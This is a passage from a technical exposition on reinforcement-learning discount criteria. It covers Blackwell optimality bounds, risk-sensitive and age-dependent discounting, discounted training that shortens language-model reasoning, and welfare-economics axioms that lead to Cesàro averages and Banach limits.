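As the later reward approaches 1, the required γ also approaches 1, even though the number of states doesn't change. So no formula that uses only the number of states can give a safe γ for every process. The formula must also account for how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary.

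Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest number below 1 such that, for every discount factor above it, all discounted-optimal policies are Blackwell optimal. They distinguish it from the threshold above which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, and say that researchers have often confused the two.

In their example, an agent picks one of three short streams, each followed by zeros forever.

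| Stream | Discounted total | Where it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | γ up to 1/4, and γ from 1/2 upwards |
| 0, 6, -8 | 6γ - 8γ^2 | γ from 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 0, 8/3, -16/9 | 8γ/3 - 16γ^2/9 | γ = 3/4 only |

The first stream is the only Blackwell-optimal choice, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But the third stream ties with it at γ = 3/4, so a program that solves the problem at that discount factor may return the third stream, whose undiscounted total is only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2.

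Trying several discount factors doesn't reveal the threshold either. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any finite list of points between 0 and 1, there is a process with only two policies in which the optimal policy changes at exactly those points. An engineer who found the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 could still miss a change at 0.9995.

### Bounds that hold for every process

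If all the rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator, we can calculate a γ that is certain to be high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik take the equation for a crossing between two policies and clear the denominators, which gives p(γ) = 0, where p is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. They show that γ = 1 is also a root of p. A result from 1979 gives a minimum distance between different roots of such a polynomial, so every crossing is at least that far below 1.

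For a process with S states, denominator m and rewards of at most R/m in size, the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 - η, where

η = 1/(2 N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N), N = 2S - 1 and L = 2SR m^(2S) 4^S.

This bound holds without any assumption about which states lead to which, but it is extremely conservative. With ten states, rewards of -1, 0 or 1, and probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1, η is about 6 × 10^(-275), so the corresponding γ has 274 nines after the decimal point. Linear programming can still solve the discounted problem in polynomial time, because the number of digits in γ grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Methods whose running time grows with 1/(1 - γ) are far too slow at such a value.

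In October 2026, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, reduced this enormously. Their bound also covers games in which each state belongs to one of two opposing players. For n states, whole-number rewards of at most W in size, and probabilities with common denominator M, every γ is high enough if γ/(1 - γ) exceeds

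4W M^(n-1) × (the largest binomial coefficient of n + 1).

For ten states, this is 4 × 512 × 462, or 946,176. For comparison, they quote an earlier bound by Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Ricardo Katz, which gives about 5 × 10^15.

The improvement comes mostly from comparing fewer policies. A policy is optimal at a given γ if no change of action in a single state would improve it, so Allamigeon and colleagues only need the polynomials for pairs of policies that differ in one state. These have degree at most n - 1, compared with 2n - 1 for the earlier ones. They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 - γ)/γ, which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1.

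A simple bound of Cauchy's then applies. Suppose a nonzero polynomial in ρ has integer coefficients of absolute value at most H. After we divide out any power of ρ, its constant term has absolute value at least 1. When 0 < ρ < 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than 1 in absolute value, so they can't cancel the constant term, and the polynomial has no root in that range.

The threshold can grow exponentially with the number of states, as a lottery shows. The agent can do nothing forever, or pay 1 to start a series of fair coin tosses. Tails sends it back to the start. Nine heads in a row take it to a state where it earns 1 per step forever. If it keeps playing, it eventually wins, so its long-run average is 1, although it pays for 512 attempts on average. A discounted agent plays only if (γ/2)^9/(1 - γ) exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.9981.

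This lottery has ten states. With n states and a chance of 1/M at each stage, the required 1/(1 - γ) is at least M^(n-1), the same power of M as in the upper bound. The binomial coefficient, which grows almost as fast as 2^n, accounts for most of the remaining gap between the two bounds.

If we want only a policy with the best average, and every move is deterministic, a much smaller value of γ/(1 - γ) is enough. Allamigeon and colleagues' bound is then 4W(n + 1)n(n - 1)/6 when n is at least 5, which recovers the cubic growth that Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson found in 1996. The choice between 1 per step now and 2 per step after 100 steps with no reward needs 101 states, and subtracting 1 from every reward makes W equal to 1 without changing any ranking. The formula gives 686,800, but the true threshold is about 144. A bound that covers the worst process of a given size can therefore be thousands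 of times larger than the true threshold for a particular one.

Blackwell optimality is harder even when every outcome is certain. With W fixed, the best known upper bound on 1/(1 - γ) grows roughly like e^(c√n ln n), while in the worst known examples 1/(1 - γ) grows like e^(c(n ln n)^(1/3)), with a different constant c in each. Fewer levels of Veinott's sequence matter than in the general case, at most a constant times √(n(1 + ln W)).

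Processes with an extreme threshold may be rare. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) let an adversary design a two-player game with deterministic outcomes, then add independent random noise to every reward. The noise makes near-ties between choices unlikely. The expected value of 1/(1 - γ) at the Blackwell threshold may still be exponential, because a few draws with very large values can dominate it. But if they cap 1/(1 - γ) at the number of strategies, its expected value is at most polynomial in the size of the game and the noise parameters. An algorithm can therefore use moderate discount factors in most cases and a slower fallback in the rest.

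### When the agent dislikes risk

All these criteria depend only on expected rewards. A risk-sensitive agent with total reward T may instead maximise

(1/κ) ln E[e^(κT)],

where E means the expected value and a negative κ makes the agent averse to risk. As κ approaches 0, this approaches the expected total. At κ = -1, a coin that pays 0 or 2 is worth only about 0.57 to the agent, although its expected payment is 1. Dividing by the number of steps gives a risk-sensitive average, and replacing T with the discounted total gives a discounted version.

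Discounting also changes the agent's attitude to risk. A reward at step t enters the exponent multiplied by κγ^t, so the agent behaves as if its κ were shrinking towards 0. Suppose it chooses at every step between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and the coin. At κ = -1, the risk-sensitive average is highest if the agent always takes the 0.6. The discounted agent instead switches permanently to the coin, after 11 steps with γ = 0.99 and after about 1,050 steps with γ = 0.9999.

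No policy is optimal for every γ near 1 here, because the step at which the agent switches actions keeps moving as γ approaches 1. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, give a weaker result for finite processes. For any fixed step n, if γ is close enough to 1, an agent that always uses the discounted agent's rule for step n maximises the risk-sensitive average. In the example, the rule for step 500 is to take the coin when γ = 0.99, but to take the certain 0.6 when γ = 0.9999. They state the result for processes in which every action can lead to every state, and say that weaker conditions are enough.

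They contrast this with a fixed γ and a step that goes to infinity. The discounted agent eventually settles on a rule that is optimal for an agent indifferent to risk, which here means the coin. An engineer who lets a discounted agent run for a long time and copies its final rule could therefore get a policy that ignores risk.

### Shorter answers from language models

Suppose a language model is given a mathematics problem and writes a chain of reasoning and then an answer. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The rewards then stop, so the long-run average is 0 for every policy, whether the model is always right or always wrong.

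Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show what the finer criteria measure in this setting. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average number of steps in a correct attempt, where each step adds one token, a word or piece of a word. If there is a limit on the length, the expected discounted reward is

p(1 - (1 - γ)(L - 1)) + an error of order (1 - γ)^2.

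Level 0 of Veinott's sequence therefore compares policies by accuracy, and level 1 compares equally accurate policies by the average length of their correct answers. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average. This also holds when the model can follow only a restricted set of policies. If that set is finite, a Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

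If γ is too low, discounting can favour a shorter but less accurate policy. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and always uses 200 tokens, and another is right 89% of the time and always uses 100. Discounting favours the more accurate policy only if γ^100 is above 0.89/0.90, so γ must be above about 0.99989.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four open models with and without discounting. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning, and did not discount the separate reward for correct formatting. Discounting the whole response had reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. A penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of itself kept the model from abruptly learning to stop early.

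| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

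Across all twelve combinations of model and test, responses became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell in three combinations, by at most 1.24 percentage points, and rose in the other nine. The largest increases were on small competition sets such as AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so they may be partly due to chance.

A developer can't use the theorem to choose γ, since nobody knows the Blackwell discount factor for such a model. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The similar test accuracies therefore partly reflect how they chose γ. When they varied γ for another model, Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounting kept shortening the responses but eventually made them less accurate.

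## What if an agent discounts less steeply as it ages?

An agent can grow more patient with age by using a fixed list of weights that fall more slowly than geometric ones, such as roughly 1/k^2 for the reward at step k. Its plans stay consistent, and the value it places on its future converges if and only if its average reward does, and to the same limit. Hutter proved this equivalence for every bounded reward stream, whether or not the environment is a Markov decision process. The generality matters because a real-world agent can't observe everything, and some losses, such as losing an arm, are permanent.

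### The value of everything from step k onwards

We count steps from 1 here, because 1/k^2 has no value at 0. Give the reward r_k a positive weight u_k, and suppose the weights have a finite sum. Let U_k = u_k + u_(k+1) + ... be the weight still to come at step k. The future value at step k is

F_k = (u_k r_k + u_(k+1) r_(k+1) + ...) / U_k.

Dividing by U_k ensures that F_k equals the reward when the reward is constant. If u_k = γ^k, then F_k is the Abel mean of the rewards from step k onwards.

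It's easy to confuse the limit of F_k with the Abel average. The Abel average fixes the starting step and lets γ approach 1. Hutter fixes the weights and lets k grow, so the limit describes the prospects of an ever older agent. With geometric weights this agent never becomes more far-sighted. Its rewards also satisfy

r_k = (F_k - γ F_(k+1)) / (1 - γ),

so if F_k converges, the rewards themselves must converge. For a fixed γ, Hutter's limit therefore exists only for streams that have an ordinary limit, which rules out the van's.

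The effective horizon at step k is the number of steps it takes to use up half of the remaining weight.

| Weights | u_k | U_k | Effective horizon | At k = 100 | At k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | γ^k | γ^k/(1 - γ) | constant | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power, exponent 1.5 | 1/k^1.5 | about 2/√k | about 3k | 300 | 30,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k (ln k)^2) | about 1/ln k | about k^2 | 10,000 | 100 million |

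The quadratic weights use k(k + 1) instead of k^2 because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k - 1/(k + 1), so the weights from step k onwards sum to 1/k. For power weights with exponent 1 + ε, the horizon is about (2^(1/ε) - 1)k. This is proportional to k for any fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 it is about 1,000 times the agent's age.

### Why the plans stay consistent

When an agent with fixed weights reaches step k, the weights of the remaining rewards are its original weights divided by U_k. Dividing by a common factor doesn't change which plan is best, so the agent has no reason to abandon the rest of its original plan. Under quadratic weights, step 2 has a third of the weight of step 1, and step 101 has 98% of the weight of step 100, whatever the agent's age when it compares them.

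Raising γ with age doesn't work as well. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.9 at step 1 and plans to take a reward of 1 at step 3 rather than 1.05 at step 4. If it uses γ = 0.97 by step 3, the later reward is worth about 1.02, so it waits. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies such agents. Their objective changes at every step, so the paper analyses their behaviour as a game between successive selves.

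Weights that depend only on the delay cause the same problem unless they are geometric, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, cite evidence that many people would choose $50 after three years and three weeks over $20 after three years, but would take $20 today over $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic weights, such as 1/(1 + d) for a delay of d weeks, produce this reversal. With these weights, $20 today is worth 20 and $50 in three weeks is worth 12.5, but when both payments are three years further away, they are worth about 0.13 and 0.31.

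Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use any list of weights at each age. They prove that its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when the weights at each age are a positive multiple of the original ones. With any other weights, the agent can change its mind. For example, suppose a later reward has 0.5 times the weight of an earlier one as judged at step 1, but 0.8 times as judged at step k. If the agent can have either 0.65 at the earlier time or 1 at the later time, it prefers the 0.65 at step 1 but the 1 at step k.

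If the weights for delays of 0, 1, 2, ... are d_0, d_1, d_2, ..., the rewards from step 2 onwards have weights d_1, d_2, d_3, ... at step 1 and d_0, d_1, d_2, ... at step 2. These lists are proportional only if each d is the same multiple of the one before, which gives Strotz's result. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) describes exponential discounting as the case where two independent properties both hold: discount factors multiply along a chain of dates, which keeps plans consistent, and they depend only on the delay. Hutter's weights have only the first property.

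An inconsistent agent can do very badly. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated agents that could take a reward of 4 at any step or work for six steps to earn 1,000. An agent that always works earns 33,000 over 200 steps. At one setting of the hyperbolic weights, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 immediately and start working at the next step, so it never started working and earned only 792.

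An agent that knows its weights will shift can plan around its own later choices. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and then choose between 3 at the second step and 1 at the second step followed by 3 at the third. Its present weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so these options are worth 8, 5 and 9. But at the second step its weights on the last two steps will be 3 and 1, and it will take the 3. It should therefore take the 4 now, which is worth 8 rather than 5. Such a plan always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several with different rewards, which they consider another reason to use consistent weights.

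### When the average and the future value agree

In his theorems, Hutter measures foresight by the ratio U_k/u_k, the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the current one. The ratio is 1/(1 - γ) for geometric weights, k + 1 for quadratic weights and about k ln k for near-harmonic ones. All three theorems require that the weights never increase from one step to the next.

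If U_k/u_k grows at least in proportion to k and the Cesàro average exists, F_k converges to it. The proof slices the weights into horizontal layers, which turns F_k into a combination of the plain averages C_(k-1), C_k, C_(k+1), .... The coefficient of C_(k-1) is -(k - 1)u_k/U_k, and the other coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1 + (k - 1)u_k/U_k. For quadratic weights, the first is just above -1 and the others add up to just under 2, so if all these averages are within ε of some number, F_k is within 3ε of it.

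With γ = 0.99 and k = 10,001, however, the coefficients are 101 and -100, so a tiny change in the averages can cause a large change in F_k. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for 69 steps starting at each of steps 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on, and earns nothing at other steps. Its average reward tends to 0, but its future value returns to about 1/2 at the start of every run. Hutter constructs such a stream for every non-increasing sequence of weights that violates the condition.

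A more natural example is the stream with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on, whose average is 1/2. The 101st run starts at step 5,051 and consists of 1s. With γ = 0.95, the future value is about 0.994 at the start of this run and about 0.006 at the start of the previous one. An agent with quadratic weights looks about 5,000 steps ahead at that age, which covers some 40 runs, so its values at the same two points are 0.505 and 0.495.

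The second theorem is the converse. If U_k/u_k grows at most in proportion to k and F_k converges, the Cesàro average exists and is the same number. We can recover each reward from two neighbouring future values,

r_k = (U_k F_k - U_(k+1) F_(k+1)) / u_k,

and add these up. For quadratic weights the result is

C_m = 2 × (F_1 + ... + F_m)/m - F_(m+1).

If F_k approaches α, the right-hand side approaches 2α - α = α. For other weights, F_j has the coefficient U_j(1/u_j - 1/u_(j-1))/m when j is between 2 and m, which is nonnegative because the weights don't increase. The coefficient of F_(m+1) is -U_(m+1)/(m u_m), and the condition on the horizon keeps it bounded.

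Near-harmonic weights violate that condition, and with them the future value of the doubling-block stream tends to 1/2, even though the stream's average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. The block that starts at step 2^n has a weight of about 1/(n ln 2) - 1/((n + 1) ln 2), which is nearly the same as the next block's weight when n is large. Convergence is slow, and the future value is still about 0.51 at step 2^20, roughly a million. With quadratic weights, each block has half the weight of the one before, so the future value is 1 - 1/2 + 1/4 - ... = 2/3 at the start of a block of 1s and 1/3 at the start of a block of 0s.

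| Stream | Plain average | F_k, geometric | F_k, quadratic | F_k, near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 1/2 | γ/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 + γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Doubling blocks | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

The third theorem has no condition on the horizon. If the Cesàro average and the limit of F_k both exist, they are equal. When U_k/u_k grows at most in proportion to k, this follows from the second theorem. Otherwise, there are infinitely many ages at which the horizon is long compared with the agent's age. The slicing argument works at those ages, so F_k approaches the Cesàro average along them. Since F_k converges, its limit must be the Cesàro average. The third theorem applies even to weights that alternate between geometric and near-harmonic stretches, which neither of the other theorems covers.

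Weights that sometimes increase can break the equality. If the weight is zero at every step on which the van earns 1, its future value is always 0, although its average is 1/2. Smoothness doesn't prevent this. Hutter pairs the runs of length 1, 2, 3, ... with the weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k^2, whose slow waves keep pace with the runs. The average is 1/2, but the 1s always fall where the weights are low, and F_k tends to 1/2 - 1/(2π), or about 0.34. (The paper prints 1/2 - 1/π, which is the limit with 1 in place of the 2.)

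### The case for quadratic weights

Hutter recommends quadratic weights because they don't require choosing a time scale, such as a lifespan or a value of 1/(1 - γ). With these weights, the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, which Hutter thinks may also be roughly true of people. Power weights in general are the boundary case in which the average exists if and only if the future value converges.

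A choice between a reward of 1 per step now and 2 per step after 100 steps without reward shows the appeal of discounting less steeply with age. At γ = 0.99, an agent turns down the second option at every age. With quadratic weights, the second option is worth 2k/(k + 100) times as much as the first at step k, so the agent accepts a one-time offer if it is more than 100 steps old. If the offer stays open, the agent does best to accept at step 241, and it can make that plan at step 1 and keep to it.

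A longer horizon also helps an agent that has to learn. According to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hutter showed that a Bayesian agent with a growing horizon eventually acts optimally in finite Markov decision processes where it can always return to any state. Exploring such a process to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible fraction of the horizon as the horizon grows. With a bounded horizon, the agent may never find exploration worthwhile.

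But a young agent with quadratic weights is very short-sighted, because step 1 has half of all the weight. Suppose it can have either a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 0.9 at every later step. It values the first option at 0.5 and the second at 0.45, so it takes the first and gets a long-run average of 0. At step 10 it would correctly prefer the second option by a wide margin. In the late-switch problem it switches at step 2 and gets only 1/2 per step. Hutter's theorems compare two ways of valuing a given stream, and don't imply that an agent that maximises F_1 will choose a stream with a high average. Starting the step count at 1,000 would help, but that brings back an arbitrary time scale.

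### Can the horizon grow too fast?

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which a good future value implies a good total. The environment must be recoverable, meaning that the future value lost through earlier mistakes tends to 0 as the agent ages. Even the van's world is not recoverable under geometric weights, because being in the wrong place always lowers future value by (1 - γ)/(1 + γ). Under quadratic weights, one lost step matters less as the agent ages.

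*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that if an agent's expected future value approaches the best achievable in a recoverable environment, its expected total reward over m steps falls short of the best m-step total by an amount negligible compared with m. The theorem assumes that the horizon grows more slowly than the time step k. The thesis warns that the result can fail otherwise, because the agent might keep spending a fixed fraction of its horizon exploring. It suggests the weights e^(-√k)/√k, whose horizon grows like √k.

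This would count against quadratic weights, but they don't seem to need the restriction. Suppose a rival to the agent follows the best m-step policy and then, after step m, the policy with the best future value. F_k now denotes the future value of the rival's expected rewards minus the agent's. Since mistakes are recoverable and the agent is nearly optimal, F_k is at most slightly above 0 at every late step up to m, and F_(m+1) is close to 0. The identity for C_m then implies that the rival's average lead over the first m steps is at most slightly above 0 when m is large.

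Exploration is another obstacle. In very general classes of unknown environments, an agent has to explore for an entire horizon again and again to be sure it isn't missing something better. If the horizon equals the agent's age, an agent that starts exploring at step 1,000 finishes at step 2,000, when it has spent half its life on that exploration. According to the thesis, no agent with a linearly growing horizon can make its average shortfall in future value go to zero on almost every run in all of these environments.

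Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected shortfall still vanishes for an agent that repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it over one effective horizon. Their result holds for any weights with a finite sum, including quadratic ones. By contrast, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results beyond geometric weights only to consistent weights that decay fast enough to keep the horizon bounded.

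### Acting on weights that depend on age

With non-geometric weights, a stationary policy may not be optimal, even in a finite Markov decision process. An agent should refuse the one-time offer at step 50 and accept it at step 300, although only the time has changed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) therefore argues that a learning program must treat elapsed time as part of the state.

The paper also approximates general weights by combining several geometric ones. This makes the calculations easier, but in any finite combination the largest discount factor eventually dominates, so the horizon stops growing.

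Programs that plan by searching ahead have a similar limit. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent that looks only N steps ahead loses at most u_N + ... + u_(2N-2) by changing its plans, as judged at step 1 with the same cut-off. For quadratic weights and N = 100, this is about 0.005. But that judgement leaves out every reward after step 100, so the bound is no reassurance about an agent that is 10,000 steps old and still looks only 100 steps ahead.

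## Which principles support ranking streams by their long-run average?

Economists who want to treat all generations equally, respond continuously to small changes and judge the same gains alike wherever they are added must, under a few further conditions, rank streams by their long-run average, at least for streams that have one. This ranking ignores any gain that reaches only finitely many generations, or a vanishing share of them. Economists who want every gain to count must give up continuity, and nobody can explicitly write down any complete ranking they adopt.

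### Equal treatment of generations

Welfare economists rank streams u = (u_1, u_2, u_3, ...) that list the well-being of successive generations. A climate policy, for example, may lower the first few entries and raise most of the later ones. Economists usually compare streams by their discounted sums. Frank Ramsey objected in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible" and comes only from "the weakness of the imagination". At a discount rate of 1% per period, well-being 100 periods from now gets about 37% of the weight of present well-being, and well-being 500 periods from now gets less than 1%.

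Some people who took Ramsey's objection to discounting seriously still discounted. According to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), Kenneth Arrow accepted, perhaps reluctantly, Tjalling Koopmans's argument that no satisfactory ordering of a wide enough range of infinite streams treats everyone equally.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, proved a precise result of this kind. No ordering of bounded streams can satisfy all three of these conditions:

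- Finite anonymity: rearranging the well-being of finitely many generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- Strong Pareto: if some generation gains and none loses, the stream gets better.
- Continuity: if a sequence of streams approaches a limit, with the largest difference in any generation going to 0, and every stream in the sequence is no better than v, then the limit is no better than v. The same holds with "no worse".

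To see the conflict, let u be the stream

0; 1; 1/2, 1; 1/3, 2/3, 1; 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1; ...

and let v be the same stream with its first entry raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, v is better than u.

The fourth block of u is 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1. Suppose we move its 1 to the first generation, shift the other three entries one place to the right, and put the first generation's 0 in the gap. The block becomes 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4. We have only rearranged five generations, so the new stream is as good as u. But it differs from v only in the fourth block, where every entry is lower by 1/4. If we use the N-th block instead, the difference is 1/N, so the rearranged streams approach v as N grows. Each is as good as u, so by continuity v is no better than u, which contradicts strong Pareto.

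Dropping continuity doesn't fully solve the problem. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) reviews later results. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical function can represent an ordering with the other two properties, continuous or not. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had shown in 1980 that such orderings exist, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that proving this requires the axiom of choice. Any explicitly described ranking with both properties must leave some pairs of streams unranked.

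### Nakamura's axioms

Nakamura keeps continuity and a complete ranking but weakens strong Pareto. In a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, he gives two sets of axioms, and the first two axioms are the same in both. Below, u ≿ v means that u is at least as good as v, u ≻ v means that u is better than v, and u ∼ v means that they are equally good. C_T(u) is the average of the first T entries of u.

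| Axiom | Requirement | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Pareto | If u_t ≥ v_t + ε for every t and some ε > 0, then u ≻ v | Both |
| Continuity | As above | Both |
| Finite anonymity | As above | First |
| One-generation additivity | If u ≿ v, this remains true after we add the same number to generation t in both | First |
| Mean consistency | If (u_1, ..., u_T, C_T(u), C_T(u), ...) ≿ (v_1, ..., v_T, C_T(v), C_T(v), ...) for every large T, then u ≿ v | First |
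| Periodic anonymity | If a stream repeats a cycle, reordering every cycle in the same way leaves it equally good | Second |
| Periodic additivity | If u, v and w repeat cycles and u ≿ v, then u + w ≿ v + w | Second |
| Fixed-step replication consistency | If for some k and every T, repeating the first kT entries of u forever is at least as good as doing so with v, then u ≿ v | Second |

His Theorem 1 covers bounded streams that have a Cesàro average. A complete and transitive ranking of these streams satisfies either set of axioms exactly when it ranks them by that average.

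The proof for the first set begins by showing that moving well-being from one generation to another doesn't change how good a stream is. Suppose the streams (3, 1, ...) and (2, 2, ...) have the same later entries. Adding 1 to the second generation in both gives (3, 2, ...) and (2, 3, ...), which are equally good by finite anonymity. By one-generation additivity, we can take the 1 away from both, so the original streams are equally good too.

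Next, suppose u has a higher average than v. Lowering every entry of u by a small amount gives a stream w whose average is still higher than v's. For every large T, C_T(w) then exceeds C_T(v) by some positive δ. As in mean consistency, we keep the first T entries of each stream and replace all later entries with the mean of that stream's first T. Moving well-being among the first T generations of v can turn them into w_1 - δ, ..., w_T - δ, because the totals match. The later entries of v's version are also δ below those of w's, so w's version is better by uniform Pareto. Mean consistency then gives w ≿ v, and uniform Pareto gives u ≻ w, so u ≻ v. If the averages are equal, adding any positive amount to every generation of u makes it better than v, so u ≿ v by continuity. The same argument with the streams exchanged gives v ≿ u.

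Nakamura points out that ranking streams by their worst-off or best-off generation also satisfies mean consistency, so this axiom alone does not single out the average. It does exclude some other rules, such as ranking streams by the lower limit of their entries, which satisfies the other four axioms in the first set. That rule gives 1, 0, 1, 0, ... a value of 0 and so ranks it below a constant stream of 0.4. But for every T above 1, the alternating stream's mean over the first T generations is at least 0.4, and its filled-in version ranks above the constant stream.

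Earlier consistency axioms used the same stream for both tails instead of the means. That wouldn't work here, because every such pair would be equally good under a ranking that ignores finitely many generations, so the axiom would make all streams equally good.

### Streams that have no average

Theorems 2 and 3 apply the same axioms to all bounded streams. Under the first set, the ranking must have a continuous numerical representation W that equals the Cesàro average wherever that average exists. If u's running total is at least v's from some point on, W(u) must be at least W(v). W(u) must be higher than W(v) if, after some point, u is better than v by at least some fixed ε > 0 in every generation. Under the second set, W(u) has to be higher only when u is better by at least ε in every generation, but W must also respect comparisons of running totals made only at every k-th generation.

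Nakamura describes this as a trade-off, suggests that neither class of rankings contains the other, and leaves a formal comparison for later work. But for bounded streams, the two classes are identical. Suppose u's total is at least v's at every k-th generation. Between those generations, it can fall behind by at most a fixed amount. If we add any ε > 0 to every entry of u, its total eventually stays ahead of v's, so W(u + ε) ≥ W(v). Letting ε go to 0 then gives W(u) ≥ W(v) by continuity. In the other direction, suppose u is better than v by ε in every generation after some point. If we lower every entry of u by ε/2, its total still eventually stays ahead of v's, so the lowered stream is at least as good as v, and u is better than v.

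These conditions don't settle how to rank the doubling-block stream. The lower limit of C_n and the lower limit of the Abel mean both satisfy the conditions, but the first gives the stream a value of 1/3 and the second a value of about 0.497. The stream therefore ranks below a constant stream of 0.4 under the first and above it under the second.

Theorem 4 replaces one-generation additivity with full additivity, under which u ≿ v implies u + w ≿ v + w for every bounded stream w. This rules out the lower limit, under which a firm's better option could depend on the vans it already owned. The ranking must now have a linear representation W with

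lower limit of C_n(u) ≤ W(u) ≤ upper limit of C_n(u).

Theorem 5 does the same for the second set, with bounds that use only the averages over the first k, 2k, 3k, and so on generations. For bounded streams, these bounds are the same as the earlier ones, although Nakamura calls them more stringent. They are the same because C_n changes by at most a constant multiple of k/n over k steps.

### Banach limits

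The linear rules in Theorem 4 are all Banach limits. A Banach limit is a linear rule that assigns every bounded stream a value between the stream's lower and upper limits, and assigns the same value after we drop the stream's first entry.

This determines the value of the alternating stream u = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Dropping its first entry gives u' = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so B(u) = B(u'). The two streams add up to 1, 1, 1, ..., so B(u) + B(u') = 1 and B(u) = 1/2. The same argument with k shifted copies shows that the value of any stream with a cycle of length k is the average of its cycle.

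A Banach limit B cannot be written as a weighted sum of the generations' well-being. If B(u) were w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + ..., then moving a single unit of well-being one generation later could not change B(u), so all the weights would be equal. Their sum must be finite, so they would all be 0, and a constant stream of 1s would get the value 0 instead of 1.

To show that the rules in Theorem 4 exist, Nakamura starts with the streams that have a Cesàro average, whose sums and multiples also have one. We can add another stream by choosing its value from a permitted range, and linearity then fixes the values of all its combinations with the earlier streams. Uncountably many streams remain, and nothing determines which value to choose for each. The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that a consistent set of choices exists, but its proof relies on the axiom of choice or something similar and doesn't provide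 a formula. Nakamura leaves open whether the axiom is necessary. Some form of it is. In the model of set theory that Robert Solovay published in 1970, the axiom fails and every linear rule for bounded streams is a weighted sum, so there are no Banach limits.

For many streams, different Banach limits give different values. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, uses earlier results to give the exact range. As T grows, the highest and lowest averages over any T consecutive entries, wherever they occur in the stream, approach the largest and smallest values that any Banach limit gives. The doubling-block stream contains arbitrarily long runs of 1s and of 0s, so its range is 0 to 1. One Banach limit that gives it the value 1 is built from the positions of its blocks of 1s. This rule averages any given stream over the positions of the first block,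 then over those of the second, and so on, and applies a Banach limit to the resulting sequence of averages. Using the blocks of 0s instead gives a rule with value 0, and mixtures of the two rules give every value in between.

The first of these rules also equals the Cesàro average whenever that average exists. So even if we require a Banach limit to agree with the Cesàro average, it can still assign the doubling-block stream a value of 1.

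| Stream | Any Banach limit | Banach limits that extend the Cesàro average | Theorem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
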